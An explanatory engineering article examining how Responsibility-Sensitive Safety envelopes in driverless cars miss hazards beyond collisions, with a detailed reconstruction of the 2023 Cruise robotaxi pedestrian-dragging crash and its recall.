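# Hazards that collision-avoidance envelopes miss in automated driving

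## What a collision-avoidance envelope checks

A collision-avoidance envelope, or safety envelope, is a set of limits on a car's distance, speed and acceleration. While the car stays inside the limits, and other road users behave within stated assumptions, it can still avoid a collision. Many developers use envelopes in automated driving systems, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver's attention. In driverless taxis, neural networks trained on large amounts of driving do much of the driving: they detect other road users, predict where they will go and propose a path. Nobody can tell by inspecting such a network how it will act in every scene, so many developers pair it with a smaller, conventional program that checks the car's motion against the envelope.

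A collision-avoidance envelope checks for one kind of harm, physical contact between the car and something else. Cars usually hurt people this way, but they can also do harm by stopping in front of an ambulance or on a railway crossing, or by moving off while someone is lying underneath. Whether an envelope detects any of these hazards depends on what it computes.

The best-documented envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance cameras and chips. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimated that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours and argued that society would want machines to be a thousand times better. Demonstrating that on the road would take some 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after every change to the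 planning code, so they wanted a proof instead. They turned five common-sense rules of driving into formulas: don't hit the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

### The distance to the car in front

The simplest formula covers two cars in one lane, one behind the other. RSS makes the rear car responsible for the gap and assumes a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and during that moment it is still accelerating. Then it brakes, only moderately. The gap is safe if the rear car still comes to rest behind the front car, which gives a minimum of

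$$d_{\min} = \max(0,\; D_r - D_f).$$

Here $D_r$ is the distance that the rear car covers before it stands still, and $D_f$ is the distance that the front car covers. If the difference is negative, it counts as zero. The two distances are

$$D_r = \rho\,v_r + \frac{a\,\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\,\rho)^2}{2\,b_r} \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_f}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
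|---|---|---|
| $d_{\min}$ | smallest safe gap, from the rear car's front end to the front car's rear end | 27.8 m |
| $v_r$ | speed of the rear car | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |
| $v_f$ | speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| $\rho$ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| $a$ | hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| $b_r$ | braking that the rear car will at least achieve | 4 m/s² |
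| $b_f$ | hardest braking that the front car might apply | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the rear car covers 7.5 m during the half second at its original speed and another 0.4 m because it is accelerating. By then it is travelling at 16.5 m/s, and stopping from that speed at 4 m/s² takes 34.0 m. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 14.1 m. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 m.

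Most of that distance comes from assuming that the front car can brake much harder than the rear car. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the same sum gives 10.8 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need 41.9 m, the same distance it would keep from a wall. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that assuming a very high braking rate for the front car makes the assumption almost impossible to violate, but also makes normal traffic impossible, because every car ahead is treated as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, since doing so means deciding what one driver may reasonably expect of another.

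The response time matters almost as much, and engineers have to measure it. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) studied cars that hand part of their planning to a remote server over a mobile network. They made a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car 500 times and timed each reaction. In 99% of trials, the car reacted within 0.319 s when it planned on board, and within 0.450 s when the server did the planning. In the example above, these times give gaps of 22.7 m and 26.4 m.

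### The sideways distance and the prescribed response

To check movement across the road, RSS first straightens the road mathematically, so that every car has a position along its lane and a position across it. The lateral rule follows the same pattern as the rule for following distance. The gap is safe if both cars could accelerate sideways towards each other for the whole response time, then cancel that sideways motion at a modest rate, and still be a small margin $\mu$ apart. This margin allows for the slight wavering of any car in its lane.

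*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) used sideways limits in simulation of about 1 m/s² for acceleration and half that for braking. With those limits and a response time of half a second, two cars side by side with no sideways motion could each drift 0.37 m before straightening out. The rule therefore requires a gap of about 0.74 m plus the margin.

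Cars on a motorway constantly break one of these rules without breaking the other. Cars side by side in adjacent lanes have no longitudinal gap, and cars queuing in one lane have no lateral gap. RSS defines a situation as dangerous only when both gaps are too small. The gap that became unsafe last determines the required action, called the proper response. A car that has come too close from behind may manoeuvre freely within its acceleration limit during the response time. It must then brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is already stationary and the gap is too small, it must not start. Cars that drift together sideways must stop drifting, and cars that meet head-on in one lane must both brake.

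Further rules cover junctions, pedestrians and blind corners. Where two routes cross, one has priority, and a car on the other must be able to stop before it enters. RSS uses a half-metre circle around a pedestrian standing in a residential street, assuming that the person needs half a second to react and can speed up or slow down at 2 m/s². Behind a parked bus, the car must allow for a hidden road user moving at any reasonable speed. If another driver breaks the rules, the car must take evasive action if it can do so within the limits of the proper response towards everybody else.

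### The guarantee and its assumptions

If every road user follows these rules, there are no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by induction over time. Before two cars collide, the gap between them must change from safe to unsafe. At that moment it equals the minimum distance, which is defined to be long enough for the rear car to respond and stop. Either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car halts, and the argument restarts from there. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that this is useful to engineers because it turns a claim about the future into a condition that a computer can check from current positions and speeds.

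The proof also works pair by pair. The car compares itself with every other road user, collects the resulting limits on its acceleration and applies the strictest one. This takes little computation because the car never has to analyze the whole scene at once.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the argument for the longitudinal rules with a theorem prover, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The key step is to show that, throughout the drive, the point where the rear car would come to rest never lies beyond the point where the front car would. They define safety as the absence of collision. Since the proof covers a mathematical model, they also derived monitors that test, while the car is running, whether its motion matches that model.

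*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identified collisions that the RSS distance formula does not detect. Weast worked at Intel, whose test fleet with Mobileye used RSS. The formula compares only the positions where the cars come to rest. It therefore misses cases where a rear car with much better brakes would hit the front car while both are still moving, because the rear car's calculated stopping point is still behind the front car's. If the braking rates in the earlier example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the original formula gives a safe distance of zero, while the corrected calculation gives 2.4 m. This does not refute the 2017 proof, which assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear car is guaranteed to. But the formula gives a wrong answer with realistic values for a sports car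 behind an old lorry.

Koopman and colleagues also list what a car would have to know for the formula to hold on a real road: tyre grip, slope, how much grip the car is already using to turn, overheated or wet brakes, worn tread, and whether the driver ahead has fitted better brakes than the factory did. A car that assumed a single worst case for all of these would keep the distance needed on an icy hill even on a dry, flat road, and they doubt that anyone would want to use it. They propose dividing the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, into many small regions with their own limits. The uncertainty is then whether the car has recognised which region it is in. They also object to calling a value a worst case when it is only very probable, as with the response times that Dehler and colleagues measured. At ten computing cycles a second, a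 value that holds 99% of the time fails about once every ten seconds. Dehler and colleagues accept this because the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later, which seems reasonable in practice but no longer meets the theorem's assumptions.

Other work takes a similar approach to RSS. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, covers the assumptions about other road users' behaviour that developers should build into models like RSS. Hasuo, writing while the standard was in preparation, singled it out among the efforts to promote RSS. Nvidia's Safety Force Field, published in 2019, gives each road user a safety procedure, usually braking. It works out the space and time that each would sweep through while carrying out that procedure, and rules out actions that increase the overlap between two such regions. The details differ from RSS, but it also controls an overlap between moving bodies.

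### What the authors of RSS claim

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it impossible to build a car that never has an accident. For example, a car boxed in on all sides on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car steers into it. They aim instead for a car that never *causes* an accident and that makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. A car can therefore follow their RSS rules and still be in a collision. Corso and colleagues simulated a pedestrian walking into the front corner of a braking car and found that the car behaved properly under the RSS rules at every time step.

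Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua also separate bad decisions from broken equipment. They note that a car with flawless electronics can still crash if its logic is bad, and RSS addresses the logic. In their follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (2018), they write that the remaining accidents would come from hardware failure, sensing errors, software bugs and acts of God. They infer that at least 99% of accidents would disappear if all cars complied, but this figure rests on their guess that such failures would affect fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations.

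The 2017 paper presents RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, the duty to take reasonable care when one's acts could harm others. That duty covers harm in general, but the paper formalises only responsibility for accidents, and in its mathematics an accident is a collision. The paper does not discuss this narrowing. It mentions cars that block traffic, but as a fault of over-cautious driving that would make the technology less useful and harder to sell, not as a danger to anybody.

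### Doer and checker

Engineers build the envelope into the car using a design called doer and checker. The doer is the complex component that drives, and the checker is a simpler, more trustworthy component that can veto or override it. Hasuo describes a version under the older name of simplex architecture. An advanced controller drives for comfort and progress as well as safety. When an RSS condition is about to fail, a switch hands control to a baseline controller, which carries out the proper response, and the switch hands control back once the gap is safe. The safety argument then rests on the switch and the baseline controller, so it holds even if the neural networks are opaque.

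That holds for the situations the rules cover. A full safety proof would need a rule for every driving scenario, and Hasuo expects writing them all to take enormous effort, since even two cars in one lane require a careful proof. He recommends the architecture partly because it can work without a complete set of rules. The checker enforces the rules that exist, and the car relies on the advanced controller elsewhere.

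Car makers also like the design because of how their industry grades components. ISO 26262, the standard for failures in a car's electrical and electronic systems, assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, based on how badly people could get hurt, how often the situation arises, and how well those involved could control it. Hazards below A are rated QM and need only ordinary quality management. ASIL D requires specification, review and testing so rigorous that they are very hard to apply to a large neural network.

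The standard allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers split one safety requirement between two redundant components so that one or both can carry a lower level than the original. An ASIL D requirement can become two at B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. Each component must be able to meet the requirement on its own, and the two must be independent enough that no single fault defeats both. For a company with a large learned driver, the most attractive split puts the driver at QM and the checker at D, but this is legitimate only for hazards that the checker actually prevents.

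ISO 26262 and its levels do not cover systems that work exactly as built and are still dangerous. Engineers call the cause of such danger a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in a system's specification or performance rather than a fault. A camera has one if it cannot make out a dark trailer against a dark sky, and a planner has one if its designers never thought of fire hoses. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers these insufficiencies under the title "safety of the intended functionality". Koopman and colleagues summarise its approach as dividing all scenarios into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Developers try to shrink the known unsafe set and to discover as many of the unknown unsafe scenarios as they can for a given effort.

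Accident reports also often mention a "minimal risk condition". An automated vehicle has to reach one when it cannot or should not go on, for example because a sensor has failed or heavy rain has taken it outside its operational design domain. SAE International, the engineers' association that maintains the usual vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The driving that gets the vehicle there, such as pulling over or stopping in lane, is the minimal risk maneuver. Despite the name, nobody has to show that the risk at that spot is the lowest available, and the definition covers only crashes.

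### How a hazard falls outside the envelope

A hazard can escape an envelope with every component in working order, all measurements exact and the arithmetic correct.

With the values used above, a standing car needs a gap of 0.66 m to a standing vehicle ahead, so a driverless taxi that stops one metre behind a parked van satisfies the distance rule even if it blocks the door of a fire station. The rules on right of way do not help much either when a fire engine needs to leave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that if a car is stuck in a junction against a red light, the driver with the green light must brake for it, because right of way is "given, not taken". By the same reasoning, the fire engine must brake for the taxi, and nobody collides. The formula does not include the fire engine's purpose, the minutes it loses, or the people in the burning house, who are in none of the pairs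 that the car compares.

More data alone would not fix this. The 2017 paper already lists temporary traffic signs and police activity among the things a car should sense. The component that plans the drive uses this information, but the minimum distance is still calculated from speeds, braking rates and a response time. The same problem arises when a car passes a stopped school bus with two metres of clearance, because the law forbids the pass whatever the clearance.

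An envelope's response to danger, usually braking the car to a standstill, can itself cause harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted in 2018 that a sudden hard stop can get a car hit from behind, so for driver-assistance systems they proposed braking earlier and building up the force gradually. That makes the stop gentler but does not address where the car ends up. In Hasuo's version of the proof, the theorem covers only the time from the start of the response until the car halts or collides. That limit is harmless in a queue on an ordinary street, but on rail tracks, in a live motorway lane, or in the one lane that ambulances need, the danger may begin only once the car has stopped. The evasive manoeuvres that RSS permits offer little help, because they must respect the same braking limits and are there to avoid a collision with a road user who has broken the rules.

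A minimal risk condition has the same weakness because it is also a stop. The car ends up in the same position in such a place whether the checker overrides the doer or the doer gives up and stops on its own.

The envelope computes distances to objects that other software has already detected and is tracking. For example, the procedure that Dehler and colleagues published in June 2026 takes the state of the car and a list of the states of other vehicles, possibly as tracks, and checks the entries one at a time. A person or object that is not on the list has no computed distance and so cannot trigger a response. If the list is empty, the procedure reports no danger.

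Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count missed objects among the basic sensing errors and want at least two independent subsystems able to detect any given object. They also require the car to act as though someone might be there when its view is blocked. But their extension of the no-collision proof to hidden road users assumes, as obvious, that a car must observe any object within ten centimetres of it. A person trapped beneath the car, as in the Cruise dragging of October 2023, is closer than that and can still be missing from the car's list of detected objects.

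## The Cruise pedestrian dragging of October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing Fifth Street in San Francisco, throwing her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi also hit her, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Within a tenth of a second it began to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) before stopping again with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries. The empty taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that had run a driverless service in the city since 2021.

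### The reports behind the public record

Almost all the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the taxi's recorded data. Exponent could not guarantee the accuracy of the information Cruise supplied, and neither report covers Cruise's general approach to safety. Long redactions hide most of Exponent's explanation of how the software works. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society adds that Exponent is known for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024).

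Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who co-wrote the 2019 critique of the RSS formula, read the same material more critically. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines of both reports, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) retells the case for a wider engineering audience. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports describe events in the way most favourable to Cruise. He had no other data, so he and Exponent mostly disagree about how to judge the same measurements.

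At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, a Cruise engineer posted in a company chat channel that the taxi had driven on after the impact, and more than 100 employees learned of the dragging before the company briefed regulators that day. In the briefings, staff played or tried to play the full video, in three cases over a failing internet connection, but never brought up the dragging themselves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits on October 24. Because of this omission, Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to conduct a review, which called the company's handling of the briefings "a fundamentally flawed approach" but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned and that the company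 dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. Koopman cites a reported settlement of 8 to 12 million dollars with the injured woman and argues that the lack of openness hurt Cruise far more than the crash did.

### The sequence of events

The taxi and the Nissan had waited side by side at a red light, with the taxi in the right-hand lane. When the light changed, both drove straight across Market Street towards a crosswalk on the far side. The woman entered the crosswalk from the right, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Times in the table start when the taxi first touched her. The events in the table come from Exponent, and Koopman read the two lowest driving speeds off Exponent's graphs.

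| Time (s) | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −7.7 | The taxi's software predicts that she will cross its lane | |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
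| −2.0 | The software loses track of her; later detections come and go | about 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 m) ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.41 | A module called the "collision checker" predicts an impact | |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
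| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The taxi sets off to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control cuts in as her body resists the taxi's motion | |
| 5.8 | The software registers a mismatch between the wheels and starts to stop | |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest | 0 |

### Accelerating towards the crosswalk

The taxi's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, had detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact. The software correctly classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her continuously until after the Nissan hit her. The taxi more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane. A learned model had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way before the taxi arrived.

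Koopman still objects to the acceleration. A driver who speeds up towards a pedestrian because of a prediction has less time to react if the prediction fails, for instance if the pedestrian turns and runs back to the kerb. Koopman also considers the acceleration a potential violation of California's vehicle code, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to reduce speed "or take any other action" needed for the pedestrian's safety. The "any other action" wording gives Cruise some room to argue that it complied. The police report cited the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian, and named the driver as most at fault.

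A distance envelope would have allowed the acceleration. Based on the published speeds, the taxi was about 17 m short of the crosswalk when the pedestrian left its lane. With the example values from the RSS formula, a car at 13.5 mph needs 10.5 m to stop behind somebody standing still. Earlier, the taxi was slower and further away, so it had more room.

But the extra speed mattered later. If the taxi had held 13.5 mph from the moment she left its lane, and everything else had happened as it did, it would have been about 13 m from the place where it hit her when she landed on the road, instead of 6.55 m. With the same 0.53 seconds to command the brakes, another 0.3 seconds for them to take hold, and only moderate braking at 4 m/s², it would have stopped in less than 10 m. This estimate is rough because it interpolates between published speeds, but the margin is wide. A rule about how to drive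 near people in crosswalks would probably have prevented the impact by changing how the taxi drove while the distance rule was still satisfied.

### A collision between two other road users

At −4.8 s, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were already consistent with a collision. The planner checked both paths for conflicts with the taxi's path, but Exponent found that it did not consider a collision between the Nissan and the woman.

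An RSS checker would have had the same gap. It checks only pairs of road users that include the taxi, and the taxi was at a safe distance from both the Nissan and the woman while she stood in the next lane. RSS also assumes that pedestrians move under their own power, but the Nissan carried the woman on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds and then threw her across the lane line. This violated the assumptions behind the RSS guarantee, so a taxi that obeyed every rule could still have hit her.

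Cruise's deputy general counsel prepared an answer for regulators saying that nobody could reasonably expect the other car to speed up, hit the pedestrian and flip her into the taxi's lane. Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable for a car to throw a pedestrian into another lane. In his view, the software could slow down when a crash is about to happen a few feet away, without calculating where the pedestrian will land.

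Exponent supports Cruise on this point, concluding that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. Drivers at night typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard, and braking from the taxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds.

The sum of those times exceeds 2.9 seconds, but a braking car also takes longer to arrive, so distances are the better test. The taxi covered about 23 m between the two impacts. A driver at 17.6 mph who responds after 2 seconds has covered 15.7 m and needs about 4.5 m more to stop, which leaves the car nearly 3 m short of her. A driver can take up to about 2.3 seconds to respond and still stop in time. That limit falls inside Exponent's range, so Exponent's conclusion holds for the slower drivers in the range but not for the quickest. The conclusion also assumes that the driver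 notices the crash, and Exponent lists reasons why some would not, such as glare or the pillar beside the windscreen.

Exponent's summary suggests that the taxi might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a brake request as late as 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her would have prevented the collision. Any request in the 2.1 seconds before that would also have prevented it, and a computer can react in less than 2 seconds.

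Dan Luu, a software writer who published detailed notes on the reports, asked a former industry executive what people would have done after seeing the first crash. The executive guessed that most would have stopped completely, while Luu expected them only to slow down. Neither had data. The executive added that most, perhaps all, automated vehicles lacked this kind of scene understanding.

The envelope would have had a much better chance in the Nissan's place. The woman stood directly ahead in the Nissan's lane, in full view, for 1.8 seconds, and its driver never braked. In a chat that morning, Cruise's chief operating officer said he suspected that a Cruise taxi in the Nissan's position would have stopped without touching her. He was guessing, but engineers design envelopes to handle a person standing in the lane ahead.

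### Whether braking at −0.78 seconds could have prevented the impact

When the woman landed, the taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 8.23 m/s, and had 6.55 m left. Let $\tau$ be the delay before the brakes take full hold and $b$ the deceleration after that. The taxi stops in time if

$$v\,\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d, \qquad v = 8.23\ \text{m/s},\quad d = 6.55\ \text{m}.$$

With no delay, a deceleration of 5.2 m/s² is enough, which is hard braking but well within what an ordinary car can do on dry asphalt. Every tenth of a second of delay uses up another 0.82 m. The last column of the next table assumes constant speed during the delay, then braking at 8 m/s², the hardest braking in the earlier RSS example.

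| Delay before full braking | Braking needed to avoid contact | Speed at contact with braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.2 m/s² | no contact |
| 0.2 s | 6.9 m/s² | no contact |
| 0.3 s | 8.3 m/s² | 3 mph |
| 0.4 s | 10.4 m/s² | 9 mph |
| 0.5 s | 13.9 m/s² | 12 mph |

Braking at 8 m/s², the taxi could have stopped in time only if the total delay was at most 0.28 seconds. Exponent, which allowed for the brakes' response time, found that the software had to request braking no later than −0.78 s, the moment the pedestrian landed. The brakes' response time is not public, but 0.28 seconds would be consistent with Exponent's finding.

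Contact was therefore avoidable only if the software needed no time to detect her and decide, and it took 0.53 seconds. Koopman is right that physics did not rule out stopping in time, and he concedes in his second paper that reasonable readers may expect a real system to need some time. Luu found half a second surprisingly slow, while the former executive did not. Luu adds that better tyres and brakes would not have helped much. The brakes had only a quarter of a second to act before the impact, and the taxi slowed by just 0.5 mph.

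A faster response would still have made her injuries less severe. If the software had responded in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.53, and the brakes had taken another 0.28 seconds, the taxi would have hit her at about 11 or 12 mph rather than 18.6 mph, with less than half the energy. Exponent agrees that earlier braking could have made the impact less severe but did not calculate by how much.

An envelope could have been most useful at this stage, but it could not have guaranteed her safety. With the earlier example values, the RSS minimum distance at that speed from a person lying still is 16.3 m. She landed at less than half that distance, so the envelope was already broken when she landed. A car that made only the minimum proper response, holding its speed for half a second and then braking at 4 m/s², would have hit her at about 15 mph. To do better, the checker must react faster and brake harder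 than the rule requires.

The braking that did happen shows one advantage of a simple check on occupied space, which works even when the classifier fails, as long as the object is visible. The software's classification of the woman had become intermittent, and it last labelled her a pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. It braked because something unidentified occupied the road ahead. The designers had programmed the software to treat an unknown object as a possible person, which Koopman counts among the things that went right.

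### Why the taxi moved again

Exponent found no hardware failure and no software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Each component worked as specified, but the taxi still dragged a woman along the street. As Koopman points out, the causes were functional insufficiencies.

When the taxi detected contact, its collision protocol estimated how severe the collision was and chose a stopping maneuver to match. The estimate depended partly on whether the front, rear, left or right of the taxi had been hit. The software determined this from where it had been tracking the object just before contact. At that moment the taxi's body hid most of the woman from the lidar, and only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact.

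The protocol treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, which would have triggered an emergency stop. For the side impact, the software chose an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Her lost classification made no difference at this point, because the protocol treated everything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The software ordered the taxi to move even though it had registered a collision with a presumed person.

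The taxi was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, so even under the wrong protocol it should have stayed there, whether or not the software knew about the woman underneath. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software concluded that the taxi had further to go. Koopman regards mapping errors as inevitable and argues that any design for moving after a crash has to withstand them.

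Nobody had time to intervene. The taxi sent a request to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona, whose staff could answer questions from the vehicles but did not steer them or watch them continuously. It stood still for 0.05 seconds and did not wait for an answer. The remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, while the taxi was still dragging the pedestrian. According to notes from a Cruise interview, one operator saw her "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not check this account, because one of the two operators declined to speak to its lawyers and the other did not reply.

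The taxi then stopped for another unrelated reason. Its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, so the software put the taxi into a "degraded state", the category for a vehicle that is no longer fully able to drive. Exponent writes that this triggered an immediate stop, but the taxi took three more seconds to come to rest, and Koopman points out that the specification for the state calls for slowing gradually. Without the wheel fault, the taxi could have driven up to 100 feet or a full block looking for a place to stop. At a meeting the next day, Vogt reportedly said it was good that the taxi had stopped after 20 feet.

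Both firms' reports correctly say that the Nissan started the sequence. Koopman accepts this only for the first impact, since the Nissan's driver had no part in the dragging. He and Exponent largely agree about the dragging itself. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without investigating. The former executive quoted by Luu was harsher about the industry's faith in pulling over, which he called "magic pixie dust".

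### Whether an envelope can represent a person under the car

A person under the car overlaps it both along and across the lane, so both RSS gaps are zero. On paper, RSS therefore forbids a stationary car from starting to move, which is what the taxi did.

One practical obstacle is that the distance formula depends on which party is in front, and the woman lay behind the taxi's front bumper. A program that sorted road users by the position of their front ends could count her as the party behind, and the rule for following distance does not stop a car from driving away from somebody behind it. Developers can fix this by treating any overlap as a separate, forbidden state.

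The other obstacle is that the software neither classified nor tracked the pedestrian after the impact, so a checker would have had no position for her. The road ahead was clear throughout the pullover, and the taxi moved at no more than 7.7 mph. For the whole 20 feet, it could have kept a safe distance from every vehicle and pedestrian it was tracking, and a more precise formula would not change this.

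The taxi had evidence of her. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on its left side from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected her legs but discarded the detection. The anti-lock brakes reacted when the front wheel ran over her, and the traction control reacted when her body resisted the taxi's motion. Above all, the software had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute, lost her beside a crash, and then registered a collision with a possible person. Koopman describes the taxi as acting as if it had forgotten her.

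Developers could therefore give a checker this information by adding a detector under the car or by training the perception software to recognise legs that stick out from beneath it. Koopman thinks that the training data probably contained no such pictures, and that recognising the pedestrian's legs would have been enough in this case. Such training would not help with somebody who lies entirely under the car.

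Alternatively, they could keep a lost person in the software's picture of the scene until a sensor finds that person somewhere else. RSS already makes a similar assumption at blind corners. But a car's sensors never cover its own underside, so a car that always allowed for a person there could never pull away from a kerb. Trackers also often lose pedestrians, such as when one walks behind a van. The assumption needs a trigger rare enough to leave the car usable, and contact with something that might be a person is an obvious candidate. The taxi's software had detected such a contact before the taxi moved again.

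### The recall and the rule against moving

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix for detecting pedestrians under the vehicle or outside the area close to it. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the fleet's overall driving record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". According to Quinn Emanuel, this was the first injury to a pedestrian involving a Cruise vehicle in more than five million miles. As Koopman notes, road deaths are usually counted per hundred million miles, so five million miles is too short a record to show much about how often rare and severe events will occur.

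Cruise recalled all 950 of its driving systems a month later, after the DMV had suspended its permits. According to NHTSA (2023), the federal road safety agency, the collision detection subsystem may improperly cause the vehicle to try to pull over after a crash. Cruise said in a statement reproduced by Autonomous Vehicle International that it had developed a software update and installed it in its supervised test fleet. According to the recall report, the taxi would have remained stationary on October 2 with the update. The driverless fleet was to receive the update before returning to service.

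The remedy addresses the decision that caused the most avoidable harm. It applies only in the moments after a collision, so it does not affect how fast a taxi approaches an occupied crosswalk or whether the planner reacts to a crash in the next lane.

Koopman proposes a stricter and more general rule that a vehicle should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it, is unambiguous. He also proposes that the vehicle wait for remote staff after any crash that may have injured someone. The principle was not controversial even at the time. According to notes of Cruise's meeting with NHTSA on October 3, someone said that the last thing one would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about whether the speaker was a Cruise engineer or an official.

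A checker could enforce such a rule with very little computation by locking the brakes after contact with anything that might be a person. It would release them only when the sensors had found each recently tracked person at a safe distance, or when a human had confirmed that nobody was trapped. On October 2 the lock would have held even though the software mistook the side of the impact and the map was wrong, because the rule uses neither the impact location nor the map. The rule does require reliable detection of contact, and the sensors might miss a light touch from a small child.

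The rule has a drawback. If an empty shopping trolley rolls into the taxi's door, the taxi must stop where it is and block a lane, and other drivers may run into it or swerve around it. Cruise had designed the pullover to get its vehicles out of active traffic. Koopman suspects that Cruise was also responding to city officials, who had complained for months about vehicles in the way of emergency crews and about stranded robotaxis, including a widely reported standstill in the North Beach district that August. He offers this only as a possibility, since the redacted report gives no reason for the pullover beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

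On October 2, waiting would have added almost no delay, because the remote staff connected within seconds and the lane stayed blocked anyway while firefighters freed the woman. The firefighters asked the remote staff to keep the taxi where it was. No distance rule could have replaced their judgment, because the taxi was standing on her legs and could have hurt her whether it moved or stayed.

False alarms would be more expensive. A remote operator can dismiss many of them by looking at video from before and after the contact, but somebody has to inspect the car in person when the cameras don't show enough of the underside or the connection fails. Koopman would have kept safety drivers in the vehicles for longer, and thinks that one would probably have prevented the dragging. A driver could also have checked under the car at once, but employing one in every vehicle would mean giving up driverless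 service. Cruise relied on field staff, who took 10 to 15 minutes to reach the taxi that night.

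## Stopping in dangerous places: traffic lanes, rail tracks and stalled fleets

A rule that keeps a taxi where it stands after a collision protects anyone underneath, but it also leaves the taxi blocking traffic. On a side street, drivers can steer around it. In a motorway lane they may hit it, and on rail tracks a train driver cannot steer at all. Automated vehicles also stop for many other reasons. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on what a vehicle can do once it has stopped, groups the triggers into faults, reaching the border of the operational design domain, and unexpected events. In each group, the vehicle performs a minimal risk maneuver and ends in a minimal risk condition.

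### What the rules require

Several standards and laws govern or describe such stops, but only UN Regulation 157 specifies where the vehicle stops, which is normally in the traffic lane.

J3016, SAE's vocabulary for automated driving, contains the usual definition of a minimal risk condition. According to its notes, a vehicle can meet this definition by stopping in its current path, or by driving further to leave the traffic lane or return to a depot. J3016 only defines terms, so it does not require anyone to choose the safest of these options.

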